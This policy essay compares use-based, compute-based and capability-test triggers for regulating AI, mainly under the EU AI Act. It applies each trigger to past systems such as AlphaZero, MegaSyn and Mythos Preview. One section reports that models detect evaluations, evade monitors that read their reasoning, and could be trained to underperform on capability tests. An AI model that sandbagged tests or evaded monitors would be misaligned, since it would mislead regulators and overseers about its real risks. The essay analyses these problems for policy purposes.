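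Saturation matters less when a test checks whether a model has crossed a fixed danger threshold than when it ranks the top models. If a test shows that a model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, it doesn't matter that several other models also get full marks. Saturation is a problem mainly when testers want to show that a model is safe, because an easy test that every model passes doesn't measure how much further a model's abilities go.

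### Models and companies that hide what they can do

A developer that wants its model to fail a capability test could train the model to do badly on it, or run the test carelessly and report a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues think reputation would discourage this, because customers see a poor result as a sign of a poor product. That is convincing for mathematics and coding. But few companies advertise their models' ability to commit fraud, so reputation gives them little reason to report a high score on the tests that matter most here.

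Their other remedies suit dangerous abilities better. They would forbid training on test questions, keep some questions secret and let the regulator rerun the tests. If the regulator found greater ability in the model using the same methods, its result would take precedence. The remedies also rely on whistleblowers, for whom the Commission's AI Office has since opened a secure reporting channel.

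A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make a low score harder to trust, though neither shows that the model hid an ability. The problem is worse for tests of what a model tends to do than for tests of what it can do. Testers can try to counter it by making tests resemble real work and by training the model to do its best on the task, but they can't be sure that either method has worked.

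Anthropic stated that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR (October 2026) examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the most detailed outside check on a company's reasoning that year. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

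If the main reason to think a model is safe is its limited capability, the safety argument depends heavily on measuring capability correctly, and it weakens with each more capable model. METR's review also shows the value of letting outsiders see confidential evidence, since METR changed its assessment after seeing the withheld examples.

Brundage and colleagues want such access to become routine. They propose that independent auditors examine a company's internal use of AI, its security and its decisions as well as its models, because a model can do harm without being released. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

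## How would each trigger have classified the same historical cases?

Audits and capability tests take scarce staff and time, so it matters which models a trigger selects for them. We can compare the triggers by applying each one to the same six past systems: three game-playing programs, a drug-discovery model, a small language model trained on games, and Claude Mythos Preview.

This new comparison assumes that the EU rules of December 2026, including the postponed high-risk rules, were already in force when each system appeared. No regulator or court has classified these systems, and lawyers could dispute some of the results.

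EU law requires only providers of models with systemic risk to test for dangerous abilities. The results for the capability trigger therefore rest on the assumption that independent testers examined every system for its ability to help with weapons, hacking and manipulation, using the methods of the time. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's database, except the small language model's, which is worked out below. "Unlisted" means the declared use is not in Annex III.

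| System | Declared use and class | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? Above 10²⁵? | What a capability test would plausibly have shown | First consequential use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | Poker research; unlisted or exempt | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | No; no | Expert bluffing, but only at poker | 2018: US Army contract, for new systems |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Board-game research; unlisted or exempt | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | No; no | Superhuman play at three board games | 2022: video compression, through MuZero |
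| OpenAI Five (2018–19) | Video-game research; unlisted or exempt | 6.7 × 10²² | Probably not; no | Teamwork inside one video game | None known; its training code ran a laboratory robot hand in 2018 |
| Drug-discovery model (2022) | Finding medicines; unlisted | No estimate | Very probably not; no | Designs for toxic molecules, if testers had asked | None known; a published demonstration in 2022 |
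| Qwen3-4B after self-play (2025) | Reasoning research; unlisted or exempt | 8.6 × 10²³ | Yes; no | Better play in a deception game; fraud and hacking untested | None known |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | General-purpose assistant; usually unlisted | No estimate | Yes; almost certainly | Working attacks on common software | 2026: finding flaws in real software |

Epoch AI's database lists the drug-discovery model, MegaSyn, without a compute estimate. AlphaFold 2, a much more ambitious scientific model, took 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so MegaSyn very probably took far less than 10²³. The database figures used here end in September 2025, before Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI estimates 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 14 months before Mythos Preview, and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. It would be surprising if Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview, a far stronger model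 than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

OpenAI Five is the closest case to the threshold, at two-thirds of 10²³. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) allow for such figures to be off by a factor of two in either direction. They also count only the final training run, because papers often leave out the trial runs before it. Adjusting for an underestimate or including the trial runs could put OpenAI Five above 10²³. It would still fall outside the European rules for general-purpose models, because it produced only game commands and played only one game.

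### AlphaZero, step by step

The title of DeepMind's paper gives AlphaZero's use as mastering chess and shogi by self-play. Annex III does not list board games, so AlphaZero's class would be the same whether or not the research exemption applied. That exemption requires working for the "sole purpose" of science, and a lawyer might question whether a company owned by Google met that requirement.

The compute figure is much less certain than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, multiplies the cost of running the network once by three, to cover both the prediction and the correction that follows, and then by the number of training examples. That formula has no term for the practice games that produced the examples. AlphaZero's paper reports 700,000 training steps with 4,096 positions in each. If Epoch AI's figure covers only those steps for the Go version, running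 the network once cost:

1.1 × 10²⁰ ÷ (3 × 700,000 × 4,096) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

In practice games, AlphaZero ran its network about 800 times before each move. The paper reports 21 million practice games of Go, and a game lasts around 150 moves. The practice games therefore needed about:

21 million × 150 × 800 × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10²² FLOP

This is about 300 times the figure in the table. An estimate based on the hardware is similar. DeepMind played the games for 34 hours on 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips, each rated at 92 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI says that large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the rated speed. At that speed, the total would be roughly 2 to 3 × 10²² FLOP.

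Even the number of games is in doubt. In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, Yamashita (2019) pointed out that the later version of the paper gives 13 days of training and 140 million games for Go, and asked whether this was a typo. If the later numbers are right, the practice games took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

These differences do not matter under the European rules. The 10²³ test counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, so on the most natural reading AlphaZero is about 900 times below the threshold. The 10²⁵ test also counts the practice games, but even the highest estimate is about 50 times too low. If a court read the first test more broadly and put AlphaZero above 10²³, AlphaZero would still fail the output condition because it produces moves, not language.

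A capability test of AlphaZero would have been short, because testers could only give it a board position and get back a move. They could not ask it for a poison or a phishing email, so they would have found superhuman play in three games and nothing to report under weapons, hacking or manipulation. None of the three triggers would have flagged AlphaZero, which was the right result judging by what the network itself could do.

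### A small language model, step by step

The SPIRAL team trained the language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by self-play on three small games. The trained copy was probably exempt because the team made it for research into reasoning. If a studio had sold it as a game opponent, that use would not have been listed.

Epoch AI's database has no entry for a Qwen3 model this small, but it gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a larger one, Qwen3-235B-A22B. That model has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them on any one token. The usual approximation, six operations per active parameter per token, implies that it learned from about 36 trillion tokens:

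4.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 22 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.6 × 10¹³

If Alibaba used the same amount of data for the 4-billion-parameter model, its training took:

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The assumption about training data is the least certain part of this estimate, but the classification would hold even if that assumption were far off. The model's training compute would be below 10²³ FLOP only if it had trained on fewer than about 4 trillion tokens, and it would need more than 400 trillion to reach 10²⁵. Since it also generates text, it is probably a general-purpose model without systemic risk.

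The games hardly affect this total, so a copy of the model that had never played a game would get the same classification. Stratagem later trained the same base model on the same three games using at most about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02% of the compute used in the original training.

The classification also brings few duties. According to the European Commission's guidelines, providers of open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. Alibaba publishes the model openly, so it might have to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The researchers who added the games would have no duties under this chapter, because their change was far too small to make them providers.

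The most uncertain step is what a capability test would have found. Self-play had made the model better at a game of deception, so a tester who included such a game would have noticed the improvement. We don't know whether the model had also become better at defrauding people, so it would be wrong to count it as either dangerous or safe.

### Misses and false alarms

To score the triggers, we count two of the six models as dangerous because each had a clearly dangerous ability of its own. MegaSyn could design toxic molecules, and Mythos Preview could write working attacks. A miss is a dangerous model that the trigger doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a flag on a harmless model. The table counts any flag, even one that leads only to paperwork.

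| Trigger | Systems flagged | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared use | None | 2 (MegaSyn, Mythos Preview) | 0 |
| More than 10²³ FLOP, with the output condition | Qwen3-4B, Mythos Preview | 1 (MegaSyn) | 0 or 1 (Qwen3-4B) |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Mythos Preview | 1 (MegaSyn) | 0 |
| Capability tests common at the time | Mythos Preview | 1 (MegaSyn) | 0 |
| Capability tests that included toxic design | MegaSyn, Mythos Preview | 0 | 0 |

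If Qwen3-4B turned out to be dangerous after its game training, the use-based trigger and the 10²⁵ threshold would each have missed another case. The lower threshold would have flagged it correctly, but for a reason unrelated to the games.

The use-based trigger does worst, but its result depends on a disputed point. If the Commission keeps the approach in its draft guidelines, an assistant that Anthropic advertised for every purpose could be high-risk from the start, and the trigger would have flagged Mythos Preview. But the listed uses are areas such as hiring and credit, so the resulting checks might never have covered attacks on browsers.

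For Mythos Preview, too, the compute trigger would have applied first, with a notice to the Commission around the start of the main training run. The capability tests came later but showed what the danger was.

Only a test designed for the danger MegaSyn posed would have caught it. Heim and Koessler expect compute thresholds to miss some risky models of this kind and say that other regulation partly covers them. Chemical weapons, for example, are already illegal. But a ban on making a weapon gives the developer of a drug-discovery program no particular reason to find out what else the program can design.

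The lack of clear false alarms is weak evidence that the triggers avoid them, because three of the six systems were narrow game programs that most of the rules were almost certain not to flag, and the list contains no large, harmless language model. Many of the models above 10²⁵ FLOP may have needed no special attention. Six cases can illustrate how a trigger fails, but they are far too few to estimate its failure rate.

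### When only the method moved

Libratus counts as harmless in these scores because it could only play poker. Its inventor later adapted the technology for the US Army, so some readers might count it as a miss. That would add one miss to every row of the table and leave the order of the triggers unchanged.

But flagging Libratus would probably have achieved nothing. If regulators had classified it as a model with systemic risk in January 2017, Carnegie Mellon would have had to test it and protect it from theft. The tests would have shown that it was very good at poker, and a stolen poker strategy is useless for planning a military operation. The Army paid for the laboratory's algorithms and Tuomas Sandholm's expertise, which he used to build new systems. The duties on Libratus would not have applied to any of these.

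The new systems would have needed their own classification, but the AI Act does not provide one for defence work because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. A stricter rule for poker programs would not close this gap in the sectors the law covers.

OpenAI's robot hand is an even clearer example, because the company reused OpenAI Five's training code without changes. Andrychowicz and colleagues still had to build almost everything else that made the hand work. Its control network received the positions of the fingertips and the object, which have no counterpart in Dota 2. A separate network, trained on a million simulated states, worked out the object's position from camera images. A rule on OpenAI Five's parameters would not have covered either network. It might also have come too late, because the robot hand appeared in 2018 and OpenAI did not publish its full paper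 on OpenAI Five until December 2019.

Once a method is published, its inventors can't control who uses it. In February 2019, 14 months after DeepMind's AlphaZero paper, a researcher at the trading firm Jane Street published KataGo, a Go program built on the same approach. By Epoch AI's figures, KataGo took about a fifth as much training compute as AlphaZero. Even if European regulators had imposed every possible duty on AlphaZero, none would have applied to Jane Street.

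To stop a method from spreading, a government would have to restrict publication or control what researchers may work on. In AlphaZero's case, such restrictions would mainly have delayed better video compression and faster sorting.

A flag might still have been useful as a warning. Officials who had examined Libratus could have asked Sandholm where he planned to use the algorithms next, though he had already publicly named military strategy and cybersecurity as possible uses in 2017. A duty on the developer rather than the model would have covered slightly more, since it could have still applied when OpenAI moved its code from the game to the robot. It would not have bound Jane Street, and it would have bound Sandholm's new company only if the law also treated that company as a covered developer.

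This argument applies to systems built from scratch for one game. A rule covering a language model trained on games would still apply when the same model was later used to answer questions or write code.

### Other cases and other dates

Choosing different game programs would have changed little under the European rules. Pluribus, Sandholm's six-player poker program, used 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 8,000 times less than Libratus, although it played a harder form of the game. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used 1.1 × 10²³. A rule based on compute alone would have flagged AlphaStar, but the Commission's output condition excludes it.

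Whether a game-playing program crosses a compute threshold depends more on how the compute is counted than on which program it is. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), a report for Epoch AI, listed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models above 10²³ FLOP and found no game-playing models at that scale afterwards. Epoch AI's later figures put both programs below 10²¹ and AlphaStar above 10²³. Most of the difference probably comes from whether the compute used to play practice games is counted. By Erben and colleagues' calculation, mentioned earlier, AlphaGo Zero used about 540 times as much compute to choose a practice move as to train on it. Multiplying Epoch AI's later figure for AlphaGo Zero by 540 gives 3.5 × 10²³.

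No single program can represent the whole field, either. Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used for 13 game systems ranged from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, with no consistent trend over time, although they did find consistent trends for language and vision.

With other language models, the result would have depended more on the choice of trigger. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would have counted as a general-purpose model, but OpenAI would have had no duty to test it for dangerous abilities. Codex, the programming model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, took 7.3 × 10²² FLOP and would have fallen just below the lower threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the higher threshold, but it classes this estimate as speculative, which means the true value could be 31 times higher or lower. Regulators would have had a better figure, because OpenAI would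 have had to count the compute itself.

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, would be the most awkward case to add. It played Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, and negotiated with human players in ordinary English. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for it. Its declared use was unlisted, like that of the other game programs, but testers could have examined its messages for manipulation. If they had found a serious problem, the capability trigger would have applied to a game system that the use-based rule did not cover. The six cases include no such example, so they may understate how useful capability tests are for games.

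The compute thresholds benefit from hindsight, because European officials chose them, and wrote the output condition, after ChatGPT had shown that language models mattered most. In 2017 the largest training runs were for Go programs, and Sevilla and colleagues date the era of large-scale models from AlphaGo, in late 2015. By Rahman and colleagues' count, a threshold of 10²³ FLOP alone would have directed regulators to two Go programs in 2017 and to no language model until Google's Meena in 2020. GPT-1, an early ancestor of ChatGPT, took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2018, about a sixth of the lowest figure for AlphaZero.

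The perfect score in the table's last row depends even more on hindsight. Testers had been measuring hacking skill for years before Mythos Preview, so they could have caught it without hindsight. But MegaSyn's developers examined the danger only after outsiders asked them to.

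## What do use-based rules do well, and how can the triggers be combined?

The use-based trigger did worst in the comparison of six past systems, but none of those systems ranked job applicants, priced loans or directed police patrols. Lawmakers wrote use-based rules mainly for tools that do these things, and compute and capability are poor predictors of how dangerous such tools are.

### Why a weak model can do serious harm

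The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a medical example. The American health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In practice, the tool missed two-thirds of cases. A test for dangerous capabilities would not have flagged it, because such tests look for things a model does too well, and the tool was dangerous because it worked badly. The danger also depended on the setting, since the same predictions would have hurt nobody in a study of old patient records.

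Simple tools for hiring, credit and policing can do as much harm as complex ones. A bank that scores borrowers with a simple formula can shut out a neighbourhood as effectively as one that uses a large neural network, yet a compute threshold would treat the two banks differently. Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the law should regulate the risks of applications, not the technology behind them. The law would then treat technologies with the same effects alike, and legislators would not have to rewrite it for every new technique.

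Use-based rules also spare harmless work. In *The case of the EU AI Act*, an opinion article written while the Act was still a draft, Gerlach points out that hundreds of applications can depend on one language model. In health care alone, the same model might match patients to clinical trials, answer their questions and summarise their records. If the law puts the duties on the model, they have to be strict enough for its riskiest application, and the developers of all the others share the burden.

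But use-based rules can also overreach. Gerlach cites a survey in which 33 to 50% of European start-ups thought their technology might count as high-risk under the draft, while EU officials had expected 5 to 15%. Those start-ups were worried about the list of uses rather than rules on models.

### The industry's case and the customer's problem

In September 2022, ten industry associations led by the Business Software Alliance urged EU legislators to keep general-purpose AI out of the AI Act. They argued that including it would overturn the risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI, damage open-source development and slow the adoption of AI in Europe (BSA, 2022). About fifteen associations made a similar appeal a year later and also wanted developers to be able to prohibit high-risk uses of their systems (Agence Europe, *Around fifteen associations call on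 EU not to impose overly stringent requirements*, 2023).

The second objection was reasonable in 2022, when legislators were considering high-risk duties for systems that had no settled purpose. It has less force against the final law, which gives general-purpose models a separate and mostly lighter set of duties. The associations also had an interest in the outcome, because rules on use, compared with rules on models, shift some of the work to customers from the companies that train the models, some of which are BSA members.

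The best reply to the associations is that customers often can't inspect what they buy. A clinic that uses a model through an online service sees only its own questions and the model's answers. It can count the errors the model makes about its patients, but it can't examine the training data or search for abilities unrelated to medicine. In Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, a response to the industry's position, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute calls for regulation "throughout the product life cycle".

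This reply supports keeping both kinds of rule and dividing the work between the clinic and the developer. The clinic knows its patients and what its staff do with the model's answers, while the developer can test the whole model. Neither can do the other's job, even if the law requires them to exchange documents.

### Is systemic risk really a risk?

Ebers makes a more careful legal argument against the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Officials can try to estimate both for a tool that sorts CVs, because they know whom it might reject and how a rejection could harm them. A model without a particular use gives them no specific harm to estimate. Ebers concludes that systemic risk, which the Act describes in terms of broad effects on the EU market or society, has nothing in common with the risks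 the rest of the law regulates.

He also objects to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold because smaller models can be just as risky. He says that politics largely determined the figure, as France and Germany wanted to keep two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, likewise criticises the Act for sorting models into only two groups, with or without systemic risk, which abandons the idea that duties should grow with the risk. Carey still thinks that general-purpose AI needs regulation.

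Ebers acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, and describes his research as independent. He criticises the Act's current use-based rules because he thinks legislators chose the high-risk uses with little evidence. He also complains that the list can catch harmless tools, such as one that finds duplicate records, unless the provider shows that an exemption applies. He would prefer officials to judge each use individually.

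His own account of risk contains an answer to his main objection. He separates risks, whose probability people can estimate, from uncertainties nobody can quantify and dangers nobody has noticed. He accepts that risk-based regulation copes badly with unknown risks and usually needs other rules alongside it. An ability that develops unnoticed during training is one of these unknown risks. The duty to evaluate the largest models is therefore easier to defend as a duty to find out what they can do than as a response to a measured risk. His complaint that providers had no guidance on what to look for is also weaker now than in 2024, because the Commission has since published a list of dangers that providers must address.

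### Users who declare no purpose

Use-based rules depend on somebody stating a purpose, and criminals don't. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* checked the AI Act against nine kinds of malicious use. It found extensive coverage of only one, state surveillance and oppression. The Act dealt partly or indirectly with four others, including fraud and cyberattacks, and barely at all with the remaining four, which include chemical and biological weapons. (The analysis predates the Act's new ban on systems that make intimate images without consent.)

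Much of this was deliberate. Fraud and poisoning were crimes before AI, and legislators did not want to outlaw them twice. The Act's duties also don't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, since checking what individuals do with it would take mass surveillance. The Elcano Royal Institute accepts these reasons but doubts that the threat of prosecution will deter many people when AI makes crime easier and more rewarding.

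Foreign adversaries have even less reason to fear prosecution. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that an Iran-linked group had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. Trevithick (2026), in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, notes that such users got help from commercial AI services despite the companies' safeguards. No list of regulated uses would have been enforceable against them. Anthropic could at least watch for abuse because it runs the service, which it could not have done if the group had downloaded an open model.

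Defenders of use-based rules can reply that rules on models won't stop determined attackers for long either. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from misuse, the most neglected of them. Resilience could mean repairing software faster to counter hacking, for example, or having banks check better for fraud. They also argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, will limit how quickly AI transforms society. If they are right, institutions will often have time to set rules for a new use before it becomes common.

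That argument works better for hospitals than for hackers, because a hospital has to buy a system, train its staff and satisfy its insurers, while someone attacking a browser needs only the model and a target. Resilience also depends on warning, which software companies had with Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic tested the model before any general release. The Mythos case suggests that defenders need both resilience and work on the models themselves, and Kapoor and colleagues don't present resilience as a substitute for that work.

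### Where the law stops: Claude in a targeting system

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes because, as the Elcano Royal Institute explains, these matters are the responsibility of the EU's member states. Systems with both military and civilian uses remain covered. The exclusion covers only systems, so a general-purpose model that a company also sells to European civilians must still meet the rules for models. But Ebers counts "killer robots" among the most dangerous applications of AI, and the Act's strictest use-based duties do not apply to them.

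An American case shows what can happen in this gap, although European law would not have governed the US military anyway. The American software company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which armed forces use to analyse intelligence and choose targets. According to Reuters reporting carried in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Maven used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude. Claude sorted and analysed information there, according to a Korean report relaying the BBC, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

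On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of a platform that ran Claude. In mid-March, defence official Cameron Stanley confirmed that the military was using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

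It is not publicly known whether Claude played any part in choosing the school. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) relays press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). These accounts also do not establish how far Anthropic had adapted its model for military work.

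If the adaptation was small, Maven is the clearest case of model transfer in this record. A model family sold for office work and programming became part of a system for choosing targets. But the reported causes point to how people used the system. Tests for hacking or weapons knowledge would not have shown that a map was out of date. A rule on the use could have required a check on the age of the intelligence and enough time for an officer to review each target. The case exposes a limit of use-based law, but it also suggests that regulating the use was the right approach and that the law didn't apply.

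With no law in place, Anthropic had written its own use-based rule into its contracts, barring mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the technology for "all lawful purposes". In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official argued that the two categories had large grey areas and that the military couldn't negotiate every use with a supplier. Targeting by itself broke neither condition. Amodei said a human made the final decision, so the use of Claude had not violated company policy.

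After the talks failed, the government used two laws to declare Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. A federal judge in California ruled for the company in August, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. In September, an appeals court sided with the government in the other case, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

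By then the Pentagon had already changed suppliers. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that Maven had stopped using Claude "months ago". Its users now had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. A supplier's contract can restrict a use only while the customer keeps buying from that supplier, and several companies evidently had general-purpose models that could do the work.

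### Compute first, then tests

The simplest combination is the one Heim and Koessler propose, in which compute decides which models to test. This saves effort, but each stage adds its own misses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of dangerous models exceed the compute threshold and that tests detect 90% of the dangerous models they examine. A regulator who tests only the models above the threshold will find:

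0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

If either trigger is enough by itself, and the two miss different models independently, the share flagged rises:

1 − (0.2 × 0.1) = 98%

The second design catches far more dangerous models, but it requires testing every model, including small ones, and it also flags harmless models above the threshold. The AI Act mostly follows the first design, though the Commission's power to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP moves it slightly towards the second.

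Legislators could compromise by adding short tests for dangerous capabilities at the lower European threshold of 10²³ FLOP, where developers' current duties are mainly documentation. The tests would then cover small language models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They are aimed at skill transfer, since they examine what a model can do regardless of what its developer taught it. If the tests for hacking, manipulation and weapons each stayed within the limits that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for their benchmarks, they would take about nine working days per model. Alibaba could easily manage that, but a university group might struggle. Tests this short would also miss some abilities, and they would still not cover a small drug-discovery model.

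The developer would also have to repeat the tests after substantial further training. For a studio that trains a downloaded model on a bargaining game, even nine days of testing could take longer than the training.

### Duties on large developers, including for internal use

A law can also attach duties to a company instead of to each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach, worry that rules tied to single models will miss risks that arise from a developer's secrets, security and decisions. A company-wide duty could cover an experimental game agent as well as a commercial assistant, without anyone having to decide which was dangerous.

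California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, is partly a law of this kind. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A company that trains such models counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and explain how they apply it.

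Under a provision that Pistillo quotes, the framework must cover how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. Developers must also send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law therefore covers skills that appear before any customer sees the model, which the AI Act may not do when a company keeps a model to itself. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models partly fills this gap. Pistillo notes that signatories promise to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models, and that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

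Internal-use duties address skill transfer when it happens. Company-wide duties can also cover method transfer within one company, as with OpenAI's robot hand, but they don't cover a method that another company copies.

SB 53 is narrower than a full company-based rule. Its risk assessments concern frontier models, so they would usually not cover a small game agent, even if a large developer built it. The hypothetical games studio used far too little compute for the law to apply to it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so SB 53 would probably not have required anyone to assess Claude's work in Maven.

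The direct costs fall on a few rich companies that can afford them, although engineers lose some time if they must assess a model before using it themselves. The greater weakness is that each developer writes its own framework and does its own assessments. Amodei has defended transparency laws such as SB 53 as the right place to start, because they give policymakers evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this is too slow if, as he estimates, very powerful AI is only one or two years away. The objection is persuasive if his forecast is right, but collecting evidence first would be sensible if progress is slower.

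### Looking again when the use changes

The natural remedy for model transfer is to examine a model again before someone puts it to a new and more dangerous use. The AI Act will require something like this from December 2027, but only when the new use is on its list of high-risk uses. A broader rule could apply whenever mistakes in the new use might kill people or deprive them of their liberty.

Vals AI, an evaluation company, ran a test of this sort in November 2026. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 a simulated targeting task, and the model marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72% of trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The result shows why the new job needs its own test, since an exam in hacking or chemistry would not have revealed the problem, but it doesn't show what an earlier Claude model did in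 February.

Such a rule makes the organisation that profits from the new use pay for the tests, but the organisation has to pay again for every model it adopts. The Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven within months, and Michael wants several models available because the leading one can change from month to month. An agency that changes models that often will be tempted to skip the tests. The organisation will also usually need help from the developer, which may refuse if it never wanted its model used that way. The rule can't help with attackers, because they won't ask for a test.

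### Lower thresholds for hazardous fields

Officials can set stricter thresholds for a few fields they already consider dangerous, as the revoked US executive order did for models trained on biological sequences. This is the only combination here that could have covered the drug-discovery model before someone used it to design poisons (a case of model transfer). Even then, a threshold in FLOP would have had to be very low to include it.

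*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes two military examples that would fall far below a threshold meant for chatbots. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. They also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

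Gupta and Reddie would therefore define an AI system as weaponised if someone intentionally used it to cause harm or if it had an immediate capability to do so, whatever its developer intended. They propose continually updated tests based on data and algorithms as well as compute. In some fields, the training data may be the most practical trigger. For example, labelled images of warship radar are better evidence of a model's likely use than its FLOP count.

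Use-based rules would place extra work on people who design medicines or study viruses, most of whom are doing work that society wants. This burden is easier to justify where a single successful misuse could kill many people. But the rules would offer little protection against a dangerous skill that an AI first develops in a strategy game.
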